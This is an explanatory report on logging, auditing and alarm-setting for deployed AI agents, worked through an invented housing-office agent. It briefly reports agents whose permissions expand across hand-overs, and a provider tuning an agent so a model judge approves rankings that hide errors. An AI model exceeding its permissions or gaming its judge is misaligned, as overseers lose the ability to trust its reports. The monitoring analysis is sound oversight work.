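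Even a simple request produces several records, often in different systems. Software engineers join them with traces and spans. A span is the record of one step, with its start, end and outcome, its own identifier and the identifier of the step that started it. A trace is the set of all spans from one task, which share a trace identifier. For case 4417 the trace might look like this:

- Handle request 4417
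  - Call the model, which requests the rules on heating
  - Look up the rules, which returns the version of 2 May
  - Call the model, which ranks the request as routine and requests a booking
  - Call the booking tool, which confirms 20 January

The order of events shows that the old rule could have caused the ranking, because the lookup returned the rule first. If the lookup had come after the ranking, the investigator would have to look for another cause.

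The records can be joined only if every system stores the trace identifier and passes it to the next. Rao and colleagues list logging across distributed infrastructure among the difficulties of monitoring. If the contractor's scheduling software discards the identifier, the office has to match the software's records by case number and time, and the clocks on two computers may differ by minutes.

Combining logs matters more when agents hand work to other agents. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests using several logs together to understand how sub-agents behave. Pan and colleagues report recent experiments in which authorisation breaches rose with the number of hand-overs in some agent hierarchies, even though the agents completed more of their tasks. A record of only the final outcome, such as a booking, would look like a success. Each span should therefore record the receiving agent's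 permissions, so that an investigator can find the hand-over where they expanded.

Each agent also needs its own identifier. If the housing office's agent logs in to the booking tool with a clerk's account, the tool will attribute every booking to that clerk. An identifier that names the agent, its version and the organisation responsible for it avoids this. *Visibility into AI Agents* notes that a tool provider can also restrict its service to agents that carry identifiers. The record for a sub-agent that exists for only a few seconds should also name the agent that created it.

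OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for traces and other operating data, is writing conventions for generative AI. If two vendors used the same names, an office could search both sets of records with one query. The project's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a span for each call to a model that produces a response or requests a tool, while *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers the agents themselves. In April 2026 both had the status "Development", so the names may still change.

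The conventions change between versions. According to Greptime (2026), a database vendor, version 1.37 replaced the field naming the AI system with one naming its provider. It also changed how chat history is stored, because recording every message as a separate event had made long conversations hard to search. Later versions added details of tool calls, spans for retrieving documents and conventions for the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools. According to TrueFoundry, another vendor, the dedicated collection of conventions was still in development in August 2026. TrueFoundry advises adopting them while keeping track of the version.

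The retrieval span and the tool-call details would have captured the crucial steps in case 4417, but the changes Greptime lists don't cover what a reviewer saw or what happened to the tenant. An office that adopts the conventions would still have to add those fields itself. It would also have to enter each new version of the conventions in its change register, so that a renamed field isn't mistaken for a sudden gap in the data.

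### Why replaying a case may not settle it

With ordinary software, an engineer can often find a fault by running the same input again. A language model usually picks each word by chance from a list of likely ones, so the same request can produce different results. During Anthropic's faults in August 2025, the same prompt could work on one attempt and fail on the next.

If a fault appears in 5% of runs, there is about a 60% chance (0.95 to the tenth power) that none of ten replays will show it, and an investigator who stopped there might wrongly close the case. It takes 59 replays to bring the chance of missing the fault below 5%.

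Repeating a run may not reproduce the original result, because outputs vary by chance, the provider may have retired the model version, the rules may have changed, and the booking tool will no longer offer the same slots. Ezell and colleagues therefore want organisations to keep each run's settings, such as the random seed (the number that starts the random choices) and the temperature (which controls how much the outputs vary). They also suggest that investigators of severe cases might get direct access to the same model version and runtime environment. The seed helps only if the provider makes it available and runs the model in the same way, and a small customer usually cannot check this.

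A replay should use the stored results of tool calls, since calling the tools again would book a real engineer. The housing office could run case 4417 fifty times with the May rules and fifty times with the October rules. If the agent ranks the request as routine in all fifty runs with the May rules and in two with the October rules, the old rule explains most of the problem, but the agent still makes the mistake in 4% of those runs under the correct rule. The replays show how the system tends to behave, but only the original record can establish what it did on 13 January.

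NIST heard similar concerns at a workshop on AI incident management on 14 May 2026. In the abstracts collected in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026), Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity argues that investigations fail unless the organisation has captured a "reproducibility envelope" before the incident. James Perry of CrowdStrike, which investigates cyberattacks, calls AI infrastructure "often unlogged". Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services advises organisations to work out in advance which logs they will need, including records of prompts and a baseline of the model's normal behaviour.

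Violet Turri of Carnegie Mellon University told the workshop that AI incident documentation relies too much on second-hand accounts. In her slides, *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (Turri, 2026), she adds that underlying causes are hard to determine from observable behaviour. She recommends validated reports from people with first-hand knowledge and a list of AI systems compiled before any incident occurs.

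NIST later summarised the workshop in Internal Report 8621. According to ExecutiveGov, a news site about US government contracting, participants asked for evidence to be better preserved and for ways to trace work across several agents. They also noted that vendors may control the technical records, and wanted contracts to include audit rights and commitments to supply evidence. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST may update its log management guide to cover AI, but has set no deadline.

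Several speakers work for companies that sell security services, and their abstracts contain no count of investigations that failed for lack of records. The workshop is therefore good evidence that specialists expect this problem, but weak evidence of how common it is.

### How much to keep, and out of whose reach

An organisation can keep a full record of every action or only a sample. Sampling works well for estimating how often something common happens, but badly for investigating a single case, which is probably missing from the sample. If the invented housing office kept a random 1% of its 20,000 monthly requests, it would have 200 records, with about an 82% chance that none of the 20 mislabelled heating requests was among them.

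Some tracing software waits until a task ends and then keeps every trace that contains an error. That would not have kept the record of case 4417 either, since every step succeeded. Storage space is unlikely to be a reason to keep less, because a month of full records at 50 kilobytes per request would take up about one gigabyte. The better reason is that the records contain personal details, such as the age of a tenant's baby. One compromise is to keep the eight fields for every case, using codes instead of free text where possible, and to keep the full text only for a random sample and for high-risk types of request.

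Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping full logs for a default period, and longer when incidents are more likely or could be more serious, such as when an agent makes purchases or helps with financial decisions. They acknowledge that some customers have agreements under which the provider stores nothing, which may make a thorough investigation impossible.

The record also needs protection against alteration, and a common method is the hash chain. A hash is a short code that software computes from data, and in practice any change to the data produces a different code. Each new log entry includes the hash of the previous entry. If someone later changes the ranking in case 4417 from routine to urgent, the hash of that entry will no longer match the one stored in the next entry.

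A person who controls the whole log could alter an entry and recompute all the later hashes, so the organisation should regularly deposit the latest hash with an outside party. The VeritasChain Standards Organization promotes a framework for AI audit trails that combines hash chains, digital signatures and outside deposits. These techniques are older than the framework and have many uses outside AI. They reveal changes made to an entry after it was written, but they cannot show that the original entry was true.

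For that reason, the monitored system should not be the only author of its record. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, recommends keeping records where the agent cannot reach them and treating the agent's own description of its actions as a claim. The log written by the system on which the agent acted is better evidence. The author argues that US government guidance on incidents during AI training and testing overlooks the logs of the accounts and access tokens through which a deployed agent acts. His company has an interest in the subject, but the advice takes little effort to follow.

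In the housing office, the booking tool's log would show what the agent booked, and the contractor's invoice would show what happened at the flat. The agent should have no permission to edit either record. Staff whose work the records might call into question should not be able to edit them without leaving a trace.

### Logging duties and standards in the European Union

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their operation. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an article from a German engineering association, says these logs are meant to identify risks and substantial changes to the system, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let deployers monitor the system in use.

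For most systems, the Act prescribes these purposes but does not specify which fields to record. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the logs must at least cover the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. They need not cover what those people saw or how long they had to verify the result. An organisation could therefore meet the article's minimum and still be unable to answer several of the questions in the table above.

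Article 19, as the EU adopted it in 2024, requires providers to keep the automatic logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26 requires the same of deployers for the logs under their control. Neither duty would cover the arrival times in a contractor's own scheduling software.

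Standards are supposed to supply the detail, but they are late. ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, was still a final draft in September 2026. It sets out common requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems. According to VDE's summary of an earlier draft, logging should cover routine operation, automated checks and interventions by people. Most of the required content concerns errors: codes, severity, retries, fallbacks and escalation. A log built around errors would have held little about case 4417, because the software worked as designed.

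A European companion standard, prEN 18229-1, matters more for legal purposes. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that European standards of this type build on the international ones and link them to the Act's requirements. Once such a link is official, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the law. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* entered public comment on 28 May 2026 and is due for publication on 30 May 2027, about six months before the first high-risk duties apply. An office buying a system before publication would do better to write the fields it needs into the contract than to ask for compliance with a draft.

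Six months may also be too short, because problems can take months to come to light. According to the Mitiga co-founder's article, a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the police in Philadelphia went undetected for 72 days, OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach by its agents, and Google needed about four months to confirm one. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. A 30-day log would have expired by then in all three cases. The housing office could keep its records for longer than six months where data protection law allows. Either way, it should suspend deletion for a case as soon as a tenant complains about it.

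## Choosing metrics and setting alarm thresholds

A metric sums up thousands of cases in one number, and someone has to decide how far that number can move before staff investigate. Rao and colleagues list baselines and thresholds among the gaps in current practice, so an organisation mostly has to work out its own.

### Service metrics, proxies and outcomes

Service metrics measure whether the software runs properly, such as response times or failed tool calls. Outcomes are what happens to people, such as how long a family goes without heating. Proxies for quality are measurements that arrive sooner than the outcome and, with luck, move with it. The invented housing office might use these:

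| Metric | Type | Available after | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests the agent answers within a minute | Service | Minutes | A quick wrong answer counts as a success |
| Tenants who write again about the same fault within three days | Proxy | Three days | Some tenants telephone instead, or give up |
| Rankings that a second language model marks as wrong | Proxy | Hours | The second model makes mistakes too |
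| Homes without heating for more than 24 hours | Outcome | A day to a week or more | It depends on contractors' notes |
| Water damage within three months of a reported leak | Outcome | Three months | Damage can have other causes |

As with leading indicators, the office should check each proxy against the outcome it stands for. In the earlier example, 20 homes waited a week for heating because the agent had labelled their requests as routine. If only five of those tenants wrote again within three days, the proxy would have caught a quarter of the failures.

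A count also needs a denominator, called exposure, which is the number of times the failure could have happened. Pan and colleagues note that organisations rarely record exposure, so they cannot turn their counts into rates. Suppose mislabelled heating requests rise from 20 in October to 40 in January, while heating failures rise from 400 to 1,000. The error rate has fallen from 5% to 4%, although the errors now leave twice as many households cold. An engineer can use the rate to judge the agent, but the repairs manager needs the count to know how many families need help.

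Outcome data arrives late because the events take time. If the office learns of water damage three months after a leak, the agent will have handled another 60,000 requests by then. In the meantime, the office has to rely on proxies.

### How a system's actions can hide its errors

Sometimes a system's predictions change the outcomes needed to check them. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that predicts which hospital patients will need readmission within 30 days. Doctors can book early follow-up appointments for high-risk patients, which may keep some of them out of hospital.

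Suppose the model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would return without extra care, and the extra care prevents half of those returns. Only 20 patients come back, so the model appears to be right 20% of the time, when the true figure is 40%. Its low-risk predictions tend to look better than they are, because the patients doctors leave without extra care are mostly the healthier ones. In the paper's simulations, monitoring that ignored these effects was the fastest method when the model got worse for everybody, but one of the slowest in some other scenarios.

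Monitoring only the patients who received no extra care avoids outcomes altered by that care, but it can delay detection of a model's errors when doctors trust the model too much. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) simulated this approach with different levels of trust in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*. In the over-trust simulation, doctors treated nearly everyone whose predicted risk was above 50%. If the risks had changed most among high-risk patients, detection took much longer than when doctors ignored the model, because few high-risk patients were left untreated. When the changes were as large among low-risk patients, trust made little difference. The simulations show how the delay can arise, but not how often it occurs in real hospitals.

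The invented housing office has the same difficulty. If the agent ranks a leak as urgent, a plumber comes the same day and prevents any damage, so the ranking may later look like a false alarm. If the agent ranks a serious leak as routine, the tenant may pay a private plumber and cancel the visit, and the office's records will show nothing wrong.

A hospital could randomly withhold the model's recommendations from some patients, where that is ethical, and compare the results. The office can't leave random families without heating, but it can ask clerks to rank a random sample of requests using only what the tenant wrote, so that the agent's later actions don't affect their judgement.

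### What a drift alarm means

Drift is a change over time in the data a system receives, or in the relationship between the data and the right answer. A change in incoming data is the easier kind to measure, because it requires no knowledge of the right answers. One common measure, the population stability index, sorts values into bins and compares today's share in each bin (a) with the share in a reference period (e):

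PSI = sum over all bins of (a − e) × ln(a / e)

The index is zero if the shares are identical, and a common rule is to raise an alarm when it exceeds 0.2. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, tested this rule on a public income dataset over 30 simulated days in which nothing changed. With 50 cases a day, the rule raised a false alarm on all 30 days. With 200 cases a day, it did so on 1.6 days on average, and with 250, on 0.4 days.

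Chance explains most of this. With ten bins and no drift, the index averages roughly nine divided by the number of cases. That is 0.18 for 50 cases, just below the alarm limit, and 0.045 for 200. The dataset also had 14 features, so the index had 14 chances a day to cross the limit. The invented office receives plenty of requests, about 670 a day, but its 400 monthly heating failures come to only 13 a day.

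A detector that rarely raises false alarms may also miss real changes. Another method in the study, maximum mean discrepancy, gave hardly any false alarms but almost never detected the change when Singh shifted people's ages by as much as 20 years. Singh reports that a stricter significance level substantially reduces false alarms, but the detailed results list the same number of false alarms with and without it, so that advice needs better evidence. The study is a single-author preprint based on one dataset.

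A drift alarm can also be correct when the drift is harmless. *Interpretable Model Drift Detection* (2025) notes that not every shift in the data makes a model significantly worse. Heating requests might triple in the first cold week of autumn, and the agent might still rank them all correctly. The opposite happened in case 4417, where the agent applied an old rule to an ordinary request, so a detector that monitors incoming requests would have found no drift. The sensible response to a drift alarm is to have people check a sample of recent cases before changing the model.

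### Auditing a random sample

Suppose the office draws 300 cases at random from the 17,000 that went through unreviewed in a month. One clerk ranks each request without seeing the agent's ranking, and a second clerk settles any disagreement between the first clerk and the agent. They find that the agent was wrong in 6 cases, or 2%, which would mean about 340 errors across all 17,000 cases.

Another 300 cases would probably give a different number. The Wilson interval, which works well when errors are few, gives a plausible range for the true rate. With an observed rate p, a sample size n and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is:

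[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For 6 errors in 300 cases, the interval runs from about 0.9% to 4.3%, or roughly 160 to 730 errors a month. The office now knows that the agent makes at least a hundred or so unseen errors a month, but not whether the number is closer to 200 or 700.

If none of the 300 cases contains a serious error, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the serious error rate of about 3 divided by the sample size, which here is 1%, or 170 serious errors a month. If the true rate were 1%, a sample of 300 would still contain no serious errors about 5% of the time (0.99 to the power of 300). A clean audit of this size therefore gives little reassurance about errors that could injure someone.

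Detecting a change takes even more cases. To have an 80% chance of telling an error rate of 2% from one of 4%, the office would need this many in each of the two periods:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96) / (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 1,140

A comparison of two periods with 300 cases each would miss a doubling of the error rate about 70% of the time. An office that can check only 300 cases a month could compare four-month blocks of 1,200 cases each and rely on faster signals in between.

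### How many alarms are right

The audit estimates how many errors there are, but it finds only six of them. To find more, the office could add software that flags suspicious rankings for a clerk to check. Suppose the flag catches 90% of wrong rankings (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves alone 95% of right ones (its specificity). If 2% of the 17,000 rankings are wrong, a month looks like this:

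| | Agent wrong | Agent right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 306 | 833 | 1,139 |
| Not flagged | 34 | 15,827 | 15,861 |
| Total | 340 | 16,660 | 17,000 |

Only 306 of the 1,139 alarms (27%) are right, although the flag sounds accurate. Correct rankings are so much more common than wrong ones that mistakenly flagging 5% of the correct ones produces most of the alarms. The share of alarms that are right also depends on a figure that the office knows only roughly. It would be 14% at one end of the audit's range and 45% at the other.

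Whether 27% is good enough depends on how much work the flag creates. It would add about 57 cases a day to the 150 that the five clerks already receive, or about 11 more each. In return, they would find an error in about one flagged case in four, compared with one in fifty if they picked at random. If the clerks don't have time for the extra cases, they may start dismissing flags unread, and the flag will then catch few errors.

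For half the alarms to be right, specificity would have to rise to about 98.2% with no loss of sensitivity, but a stricter threshold usually lets more errors through. The office can set different thresholds for different requests. It might accept ten false alarms for every real one when a request mentions gas, heating or water near wiring, but not when it is about a dripping tap.

### Language models as judges

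The flag may come from a language model that reads the request and the agent's ranking and decides whether the ranking is right. Developers call this "LLM-as-a-judge". It's cheap enough to run on every case, but the share of cases the judge marks as wrong is a poor estimate of the error rate. In the table above, the judge would mark 6.7% of cases as wrong (1,139 out of 17,000), more than three times the true error rate.

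Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the bias can go in either direction. If a judge recognises 90% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones, its score is too generous when the true accuracy is below 75% and too harsh when it is above. They correct the score with a formula that Rogan and Gladen devised in 1978. For error rates, it is:

corrected error rate = (share flagged − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

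For the invented office, (0.067 − 0.05) / 0.85 gives 0.02, the true rate. To use the formula, the office needs to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, meaning cases that both the judge and people have labelled. Lee and colleagues treat the human labels as correct, so any mistakes the clerks make will carry over into these estimates.

The correction is unreliable when errors are rare. If the judge's specificity were 94% and the office believed it was 95%, the corrected rate would be 3.2% instead of 2%. With 200 correctly ranked cases in the calibration set, the corrected rate would be uncertain by about 3.5 percentage points either way, which is worse than the plain audit of 300. The office would need about 960 correctly ranked cases to match the audit. A judge is therefore more useful here for finding errors than for estimating how often they occur.

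Another method, PPI++, uses the judge only to adjust the error rate that people found in the sample. It adds to that rate a fraction of the difference between the judge's flag rate on all cases and its flag rate on the sample. With the invented judge, this would make 300 human labels about as informative as 390, a modest gain that requires no extra work from the clerks.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that reusing an old calibration for a new model can give misleading results. The formula's denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus one, measures how informative the judge is, with zero meaning no better than chance. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. In the more problematic of the two subjects tested, a comparison using a shared calibration gave high confidence that the worse model was better.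 In Fiedler's simulations, PPI++ with separate labels for each model was more stable. If the provider of the housing agent installs a new model, the office should therefore label a new calibration set before concluding that the agent has improved.

The judge can change as well, since it is often a model that another company hosts and updates. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes an anchor set, a fixed collection of old cases with human labels that the current judge keeps rescoring. The agent cannot affect these cases, so if their scores move, the judge must have changed. In Li's tests, the method detected an unannounced change of judge model in all 60 runs. When Li gave the judge stricter instructions, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on one dataset and in all 240 on another. The work is a single-author preprint, but an office could copy the basic idea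 with a spreadsheet and a couple of hundred old requests.

*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) warns that its calibration method may not protect groups missing from the calibration data. If the clerks' labelled cases include no requests written in Turkish, the office can't tell from those cases how well the judge handles such requests.

### Why repeated checks raise false alarms

When nothing has changed, a 5% significance test has a one-in-twenty chance of raising a false alarm each time the office runs it. If the office runs it on fresh data every month, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46% (1 − 0.95¹²). Dashboards make this worse because they recalculate with every new case. Li reran a standard 5% test after every new case on streams in which nothing changed, and it raised an alarm in 75% of them. In streams with a real change, 16 of the test's 60 detections came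 before the change. *E-valuator* (2025) points out that a well-calibrated score doesn't solve the problem, because calibration gives no direct information about the false-alarm rate under repeated checking.

An anytime-valid test keeps its false-alarm limit however often someone looks. One version, which *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) summarises, multiplies together the evidence from each case:

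M = product over all cases of (probability of the result if the system has got worse) / (probability of the result if it has not)

Suppose the invented office wants to know whether the error rate has risen from 2% to 4%. M starts at 1. Each error the auditors find multiplies it by 0.04 / 0.02 = 2, and each correct ranking multiplies it by 0.96 / 0.98, or about 0.98. If the error rate is still 2%, M does not grow on average, and Ville's inequality guarantees that the chance of it ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. The office can therefore check M after every case and raise an alarm when it reaches 20, with a total false-alarm risk of at most 5%.

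After 300 cases with 6 errors, M would be about 0.15, which is mild evidence that the rate has not risen. With 12 errors M would be about 11, and with 13 it would be 22 and trigger the alarm. If the rate had doubled from the start, the alarm would trigger after around 380 cases on average. That is far fewer than the 1,140 in each period above, largely because this test compares the data with a fixed 2% instead of estimating two unknown rates.

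The fixed rate is also a weakness. If the agent had always made 3% errors, M would rise slowly and eventually trigger an alarm although nothing had changed. The office can treat 2% as the highest rate it will accept, so that an alarm at 3% is correct whether or not the agent has got worse. Pan and colleagues also warn that events in a live stream often depend on one another, as when one storm produces fifty similar leaks. Drawing audit cases at random over the whole month reduces this problem.

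A long good period makes M very small, so a later deterioration has a lot to make up. The cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, deals with this by never letting the total fall below zero:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + ln of the latest factor)

Each error adds 0.69 and each correct ranking subtracts about 0.02. A CUSUM chart usually detects a late change sooner, but it will give a false alarm if it runs long enough, so its designer chooses a limit for a stated period. In 2023 simulations, Feng and colleagues set the limits to keep the false-alarm risk at 10% over 4,000 observations. Either method suits a steady flow of audited cases, and similar tests can run on complaints.

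### How an average hides a small group

A system with an overall error rate of 2% can still work badly for one group. Suppose 500 of the invented office's 17,000 unreviewed requests come from tenants who write in a language the agent handles poorly. The agent misjudges 100 of those requests (20%) and 240 of the other 16,500 (about 1.5%). That makes 340 errors in total, the same 2% as before.

The random audit would include about nine requests from this group, with perhaps two errors among them, too few to reveal a pattern. If the group's error rate then doubled to 40%, the overall rate would rise to only 2.6%. Detecting that change by comparing random samples would take about 10,000 cases in each period.

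Li found the same effect in an experiment where quality fell slightly on only one topic. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected the decline, even when a stronger judge checked 30% of the cases. Separate monitors for each topic detected it with the same amount of checking.

However, separate monitoring requires enough data from each group to set a sensible threshold, and every additional test is another chance of a false alarm, as Feng and colleagues note in the 2023 paper. If 20 groups are tested independently, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Dividing the 5% among the groups (the Bonferroni correction) lowers this overall risk but makes each test less sensitive. Separate monitoring also works only if someone has chosen the right groups in advance.

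The invented office would do better to start with a few groups for whom a mistake is especially serious or likely, such as tenants with infants, tenants who depend on medical equipment, and tenants who write in another language. It could audit 100 cases from each group every month in addition to the random 300. When it calculates the overall rate, it must weight each group by its real share of requests, or the extra cases will make the agent look worse than it is.

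### When a metric becomes a target

Rao and colleagues report that workshop participants also raised Goodhart's law, which in its common form holds that a measure stops being reliable once people are under pressure to improve it. The participants also mentioned the streetlight effect, the tendency to look where data are easy to find.

Suppose the housing office, where the agent currently handles 85% of requests without a clerk, promises the provider a bonus for reaching 90%. The provider can earn it by making the agent refer 2,000 requests a month to clerks instead of 3,000. The extra 1,000 unreviewed requests are likely to include many difficult ones, since the routing rule previously selected them for a clerk. If 10% of them go wrong, the office will have paid a bonus for a change that causes 100 more errors a month, while its dashboard shows an improvement.

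Part of the mistake is to treat a referral as a failure. Pan and colleagues argue that a system has worked reliably when it detects that its reasoning is incomplete and passes the case to a person. The office could pay the bonus only if the audited error rate stays below a limit, and it should choose the audit cases after the month ends so that nobody can give them special treatment.

A model judge can also become a target. If the provider keeps adjusting the agent's prompt until the judge approves more rankings, approvals may rise only because the agent now makes errors that the judge misses. The anchor set would not reveal this, because the judge's scores on those old cases would stay the same. Clerks would have to label new cases, including some that the judge approved, and check whether it now misses a larger share of the errors.

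## Reading approvals, overrides and stops by operators

Every time a clerk at the invented housing office accepts or changes one of the agent's rankings, the office gets a human judgement on a real request without extra work. The 3,000 referred requests a month yield ten times as many judgements as the random audit of 300. But these judgements are harder to interpret, because the clerk has already seen the agent's answer, may be in a hurry, and works only on requests that the routing rule selected.

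### Which interventions to record

Overrides are the easiest interventions to count, but operators also correct or avoid a system in several other ways. Any of these interventions can happen for reasons other than a system error.

| Intervention | Example from the invented housing office | Possible cause other than an error by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Edit | A clerk rewrites the agent's summary but keeps the ranking | The clerk prefers different wording |
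| Override | A clerk changes "routine" to "urgent" | The tenant mentioned something by telephone that the agent never received |
| Interruption | A clerk halts the agent halfway through a booking | The tenant has just rung to change the request |
| Stop | The repairs manager suspends all bookings for a day | The contractors are on strike |
| Reassignment | A clerk passes a request to a surveyor | The clerk lacks the time or the knowledge |
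| Workaround | A clerk books an electrician by telephone | The booking tool is slow |
| Quiet disuse | A clerk ignores the agent's summaries and reads only the tenants' messages | Habit |

Workarounds and disuse seldom appear in the agent's own log. To find them, the office could look for contractors' invoices that match no booking, or ask the clerks.

*Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use* (2025), a review of research on automatic medicine cabinets in hospitals, reports that queues can lead nurses to use the override function as a workaround. It also links high override rates to confusion about which overrides the rules allow. Override counts can therefore partly reflect these conditions rather than nurses' judgment of the cabinet's software.

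Users of Claude Code can avoid reviewing its actions altogether. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. About 62% of users have at some point used that mode or told the tool to stop asking about shell commands. Counting only the answers to permission prompts would miss these choices.

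Approvals belong in the record too, although they are weak evidence that an action was right. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents to them. Most prompts are probably for harmless commands, as the company acknowledges, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Still, users apparently think harder about a plan than about another request to run a command.

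The record should also show which interventions were available to the operator. Gaube and colleagues note that to intervene, people must understand enough to recognise a problem and have enough control to act on it. They warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. If the clerks have no stop button, a year without a stop is not evidence of how well the agent performed.

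### Getting a reason at low cost

An override shows that a clerk disagreed with the agent, but not why. Explaining every override would take clerks effort, and Rao and colleagues list the burden on users among the open questions in monitoring.

People in a hurry also give poor explanations. At two Saudi hospitals, users who overrode a medication alert could choose from a menu of eleven reasons. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* found that they gave no reason for 37.7% of the roughly 4.2 million overridden alerts. For another 43.3% they chose "physician approved override", which records who allowed the override but not why. They typed a comment in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and 68% of those comments were meaningless characters such as "CCCC".

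A shorter list of override reasons worked better in an alert about blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) counted 742 overrides among 1,243 alerts. Users gave one of five reasons for each override and chose "other" only 81 times. The most common reason, given 283 times, was that the doctor would repeat the measurement. This is useful to whoever maintains the alert because it suggests that the alert often appears before anyone trusts the reading. The comparison is only suggestive, since the two settings differ in much more than the length of the list.

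The wording of the options also matters. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues found in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* that many override reasons described the alert as inaccurate. Some deferred to another person, although other users often couldn't see the reason.

In the invented office, one tap on a list of five reasons would probably be enough to explain an override: wrong ranking, missing or outdated information, no suitable contractor, changed circumstances, or other. The first four point to different parts of the deployed system. At three seconds a tap, 240 overrides would take the clerks 12 minutes a month. A comment box should be available but optional, because making it compulsory would lead to more entries like "CCCC".

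An earlier study at Partners HealthCare, a US hospital group, found that voluntary comments can be informative. According to Healthcare IT News' *How 'cranky comments' can help spot CDS alert errors*, the idea arose when a student researcher reviewing overridden alerts happened to notice some odd comments, which led to the discovery of five faulty alerts. In *Cranky comments*, Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2018) then classified by hand every alert rule with at least ten override comments.

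*Identifying broken clinical decision support alerts using natural language processing*, a summary by the software vendor Extract Systems, reports that of 120 rules, 62 were broken, 13 worked but could be improved, and 45 were sound. Ranking the rules by how often doctors commented on them was worse at finding the broken ones than ordering them randomly. A statistical text classifier did best, and a simple search for irritated comments also did well with less work.

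Aaron and colleagues therefore recommend routine monitoring of override comments, with attention to strongly negative ones. Their sample came from one organisation and left out rules with few comments, so it doesn't show that half of all clinical alerts are broken. With 240 overrides a month, somebody at the housing office could read every comment in an hour or two, without needing a classifier.

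Comments can also reveal faults that counts don't show. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes an alert that appears if a doctor starts checking a patient's medicines before the pharmacist has finished. The medical rule behind it may be sensible, but the alert comes at the wrong moment, and a doctor can explain this in a short comment.

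### Why a falling override rate is ambiguous

Suppose the clerks at the invented office override 240 of 3,000 referred requests in one month and 90 of 3,000 six months later, so the override rate falls from 8% to 3%. The agent may have improved, the routing rule may be sending the clerks easier requests, or the clerks may be paying less attention. All three could also be true at once.

The office can measure attention with planted cases, which are test requests to which it has deliberately attached a wrong ranking. If the clerks catch 90% of them, they probably catch about 90% of real errors of similar difficulty. Assuming for the moment that every override was right, the number of real errors is roughly the number of overrides divided by the catch rate:

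| | First month | Six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Referred requests | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Overrides | 240 | 90 |
| Planted errors that clerks caught | 36 of 40 (90%) | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Estimated errors by the agent | 240 / 0.9 ≈ 267 | 90 / 0.6 = 150 |
| Estimated errors that clerks missed | 27 | 60 |

Overrides fell by 62.5%, but the agent's errors fell by only about 44%, and the number of errors that clerks missed more than doubled. A manager who saw only the override rate would think the service was improving while more tenants were getting the wrong response.

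Forty planted cases give only a rough estimate of the catch rate. The Wilson interval runs from 77% to 96% in the first month and from 45% to 74% later. These rates imply roughly 250 to 310 errors in total at first and 120 to 200 later, so the fall in errors looks real. The doubling of missed errors is less certain because the range of about 10 to 70 at first overlaps with the later range of about 30 to 110.

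Clerks can also be wrong when they override. If one in ten overrides was a mistake in both months, the estimates would drop to 240 and 135 errors. A blind audit of some overridden requests would show how often this happens.

Even a real fall in errors doesn't prove that the agent has improved. Suppose it gets one in five difficult requests wrong and one in 30 simple ones. With 1,000 difficult and 2,000 simple requests, it would make 267 errors. With 300 difficult and 2,700 simple ones, it would make 150. The improvement in the table could therefore come entirely from a change in which requests reach the clerks.

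If those 700 difficult requests now go through unreviewed, they would produce another 140 errors that no clerk sees. The season could also explain the change, since a mild month brings fewer heating failures. Similarly, *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* notes that override rates for one emergency-department alert depend on the number of patients and how ill they are.

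The change register should show whether anyone altered the routing rule. The office can also compare overrides within each type of request, and run a fixed set of previously referred requests through the current agent. If the agent makes fewer mistakes on them than before, it has improved on requests of that kind, regardless of how attentive the clerks are.

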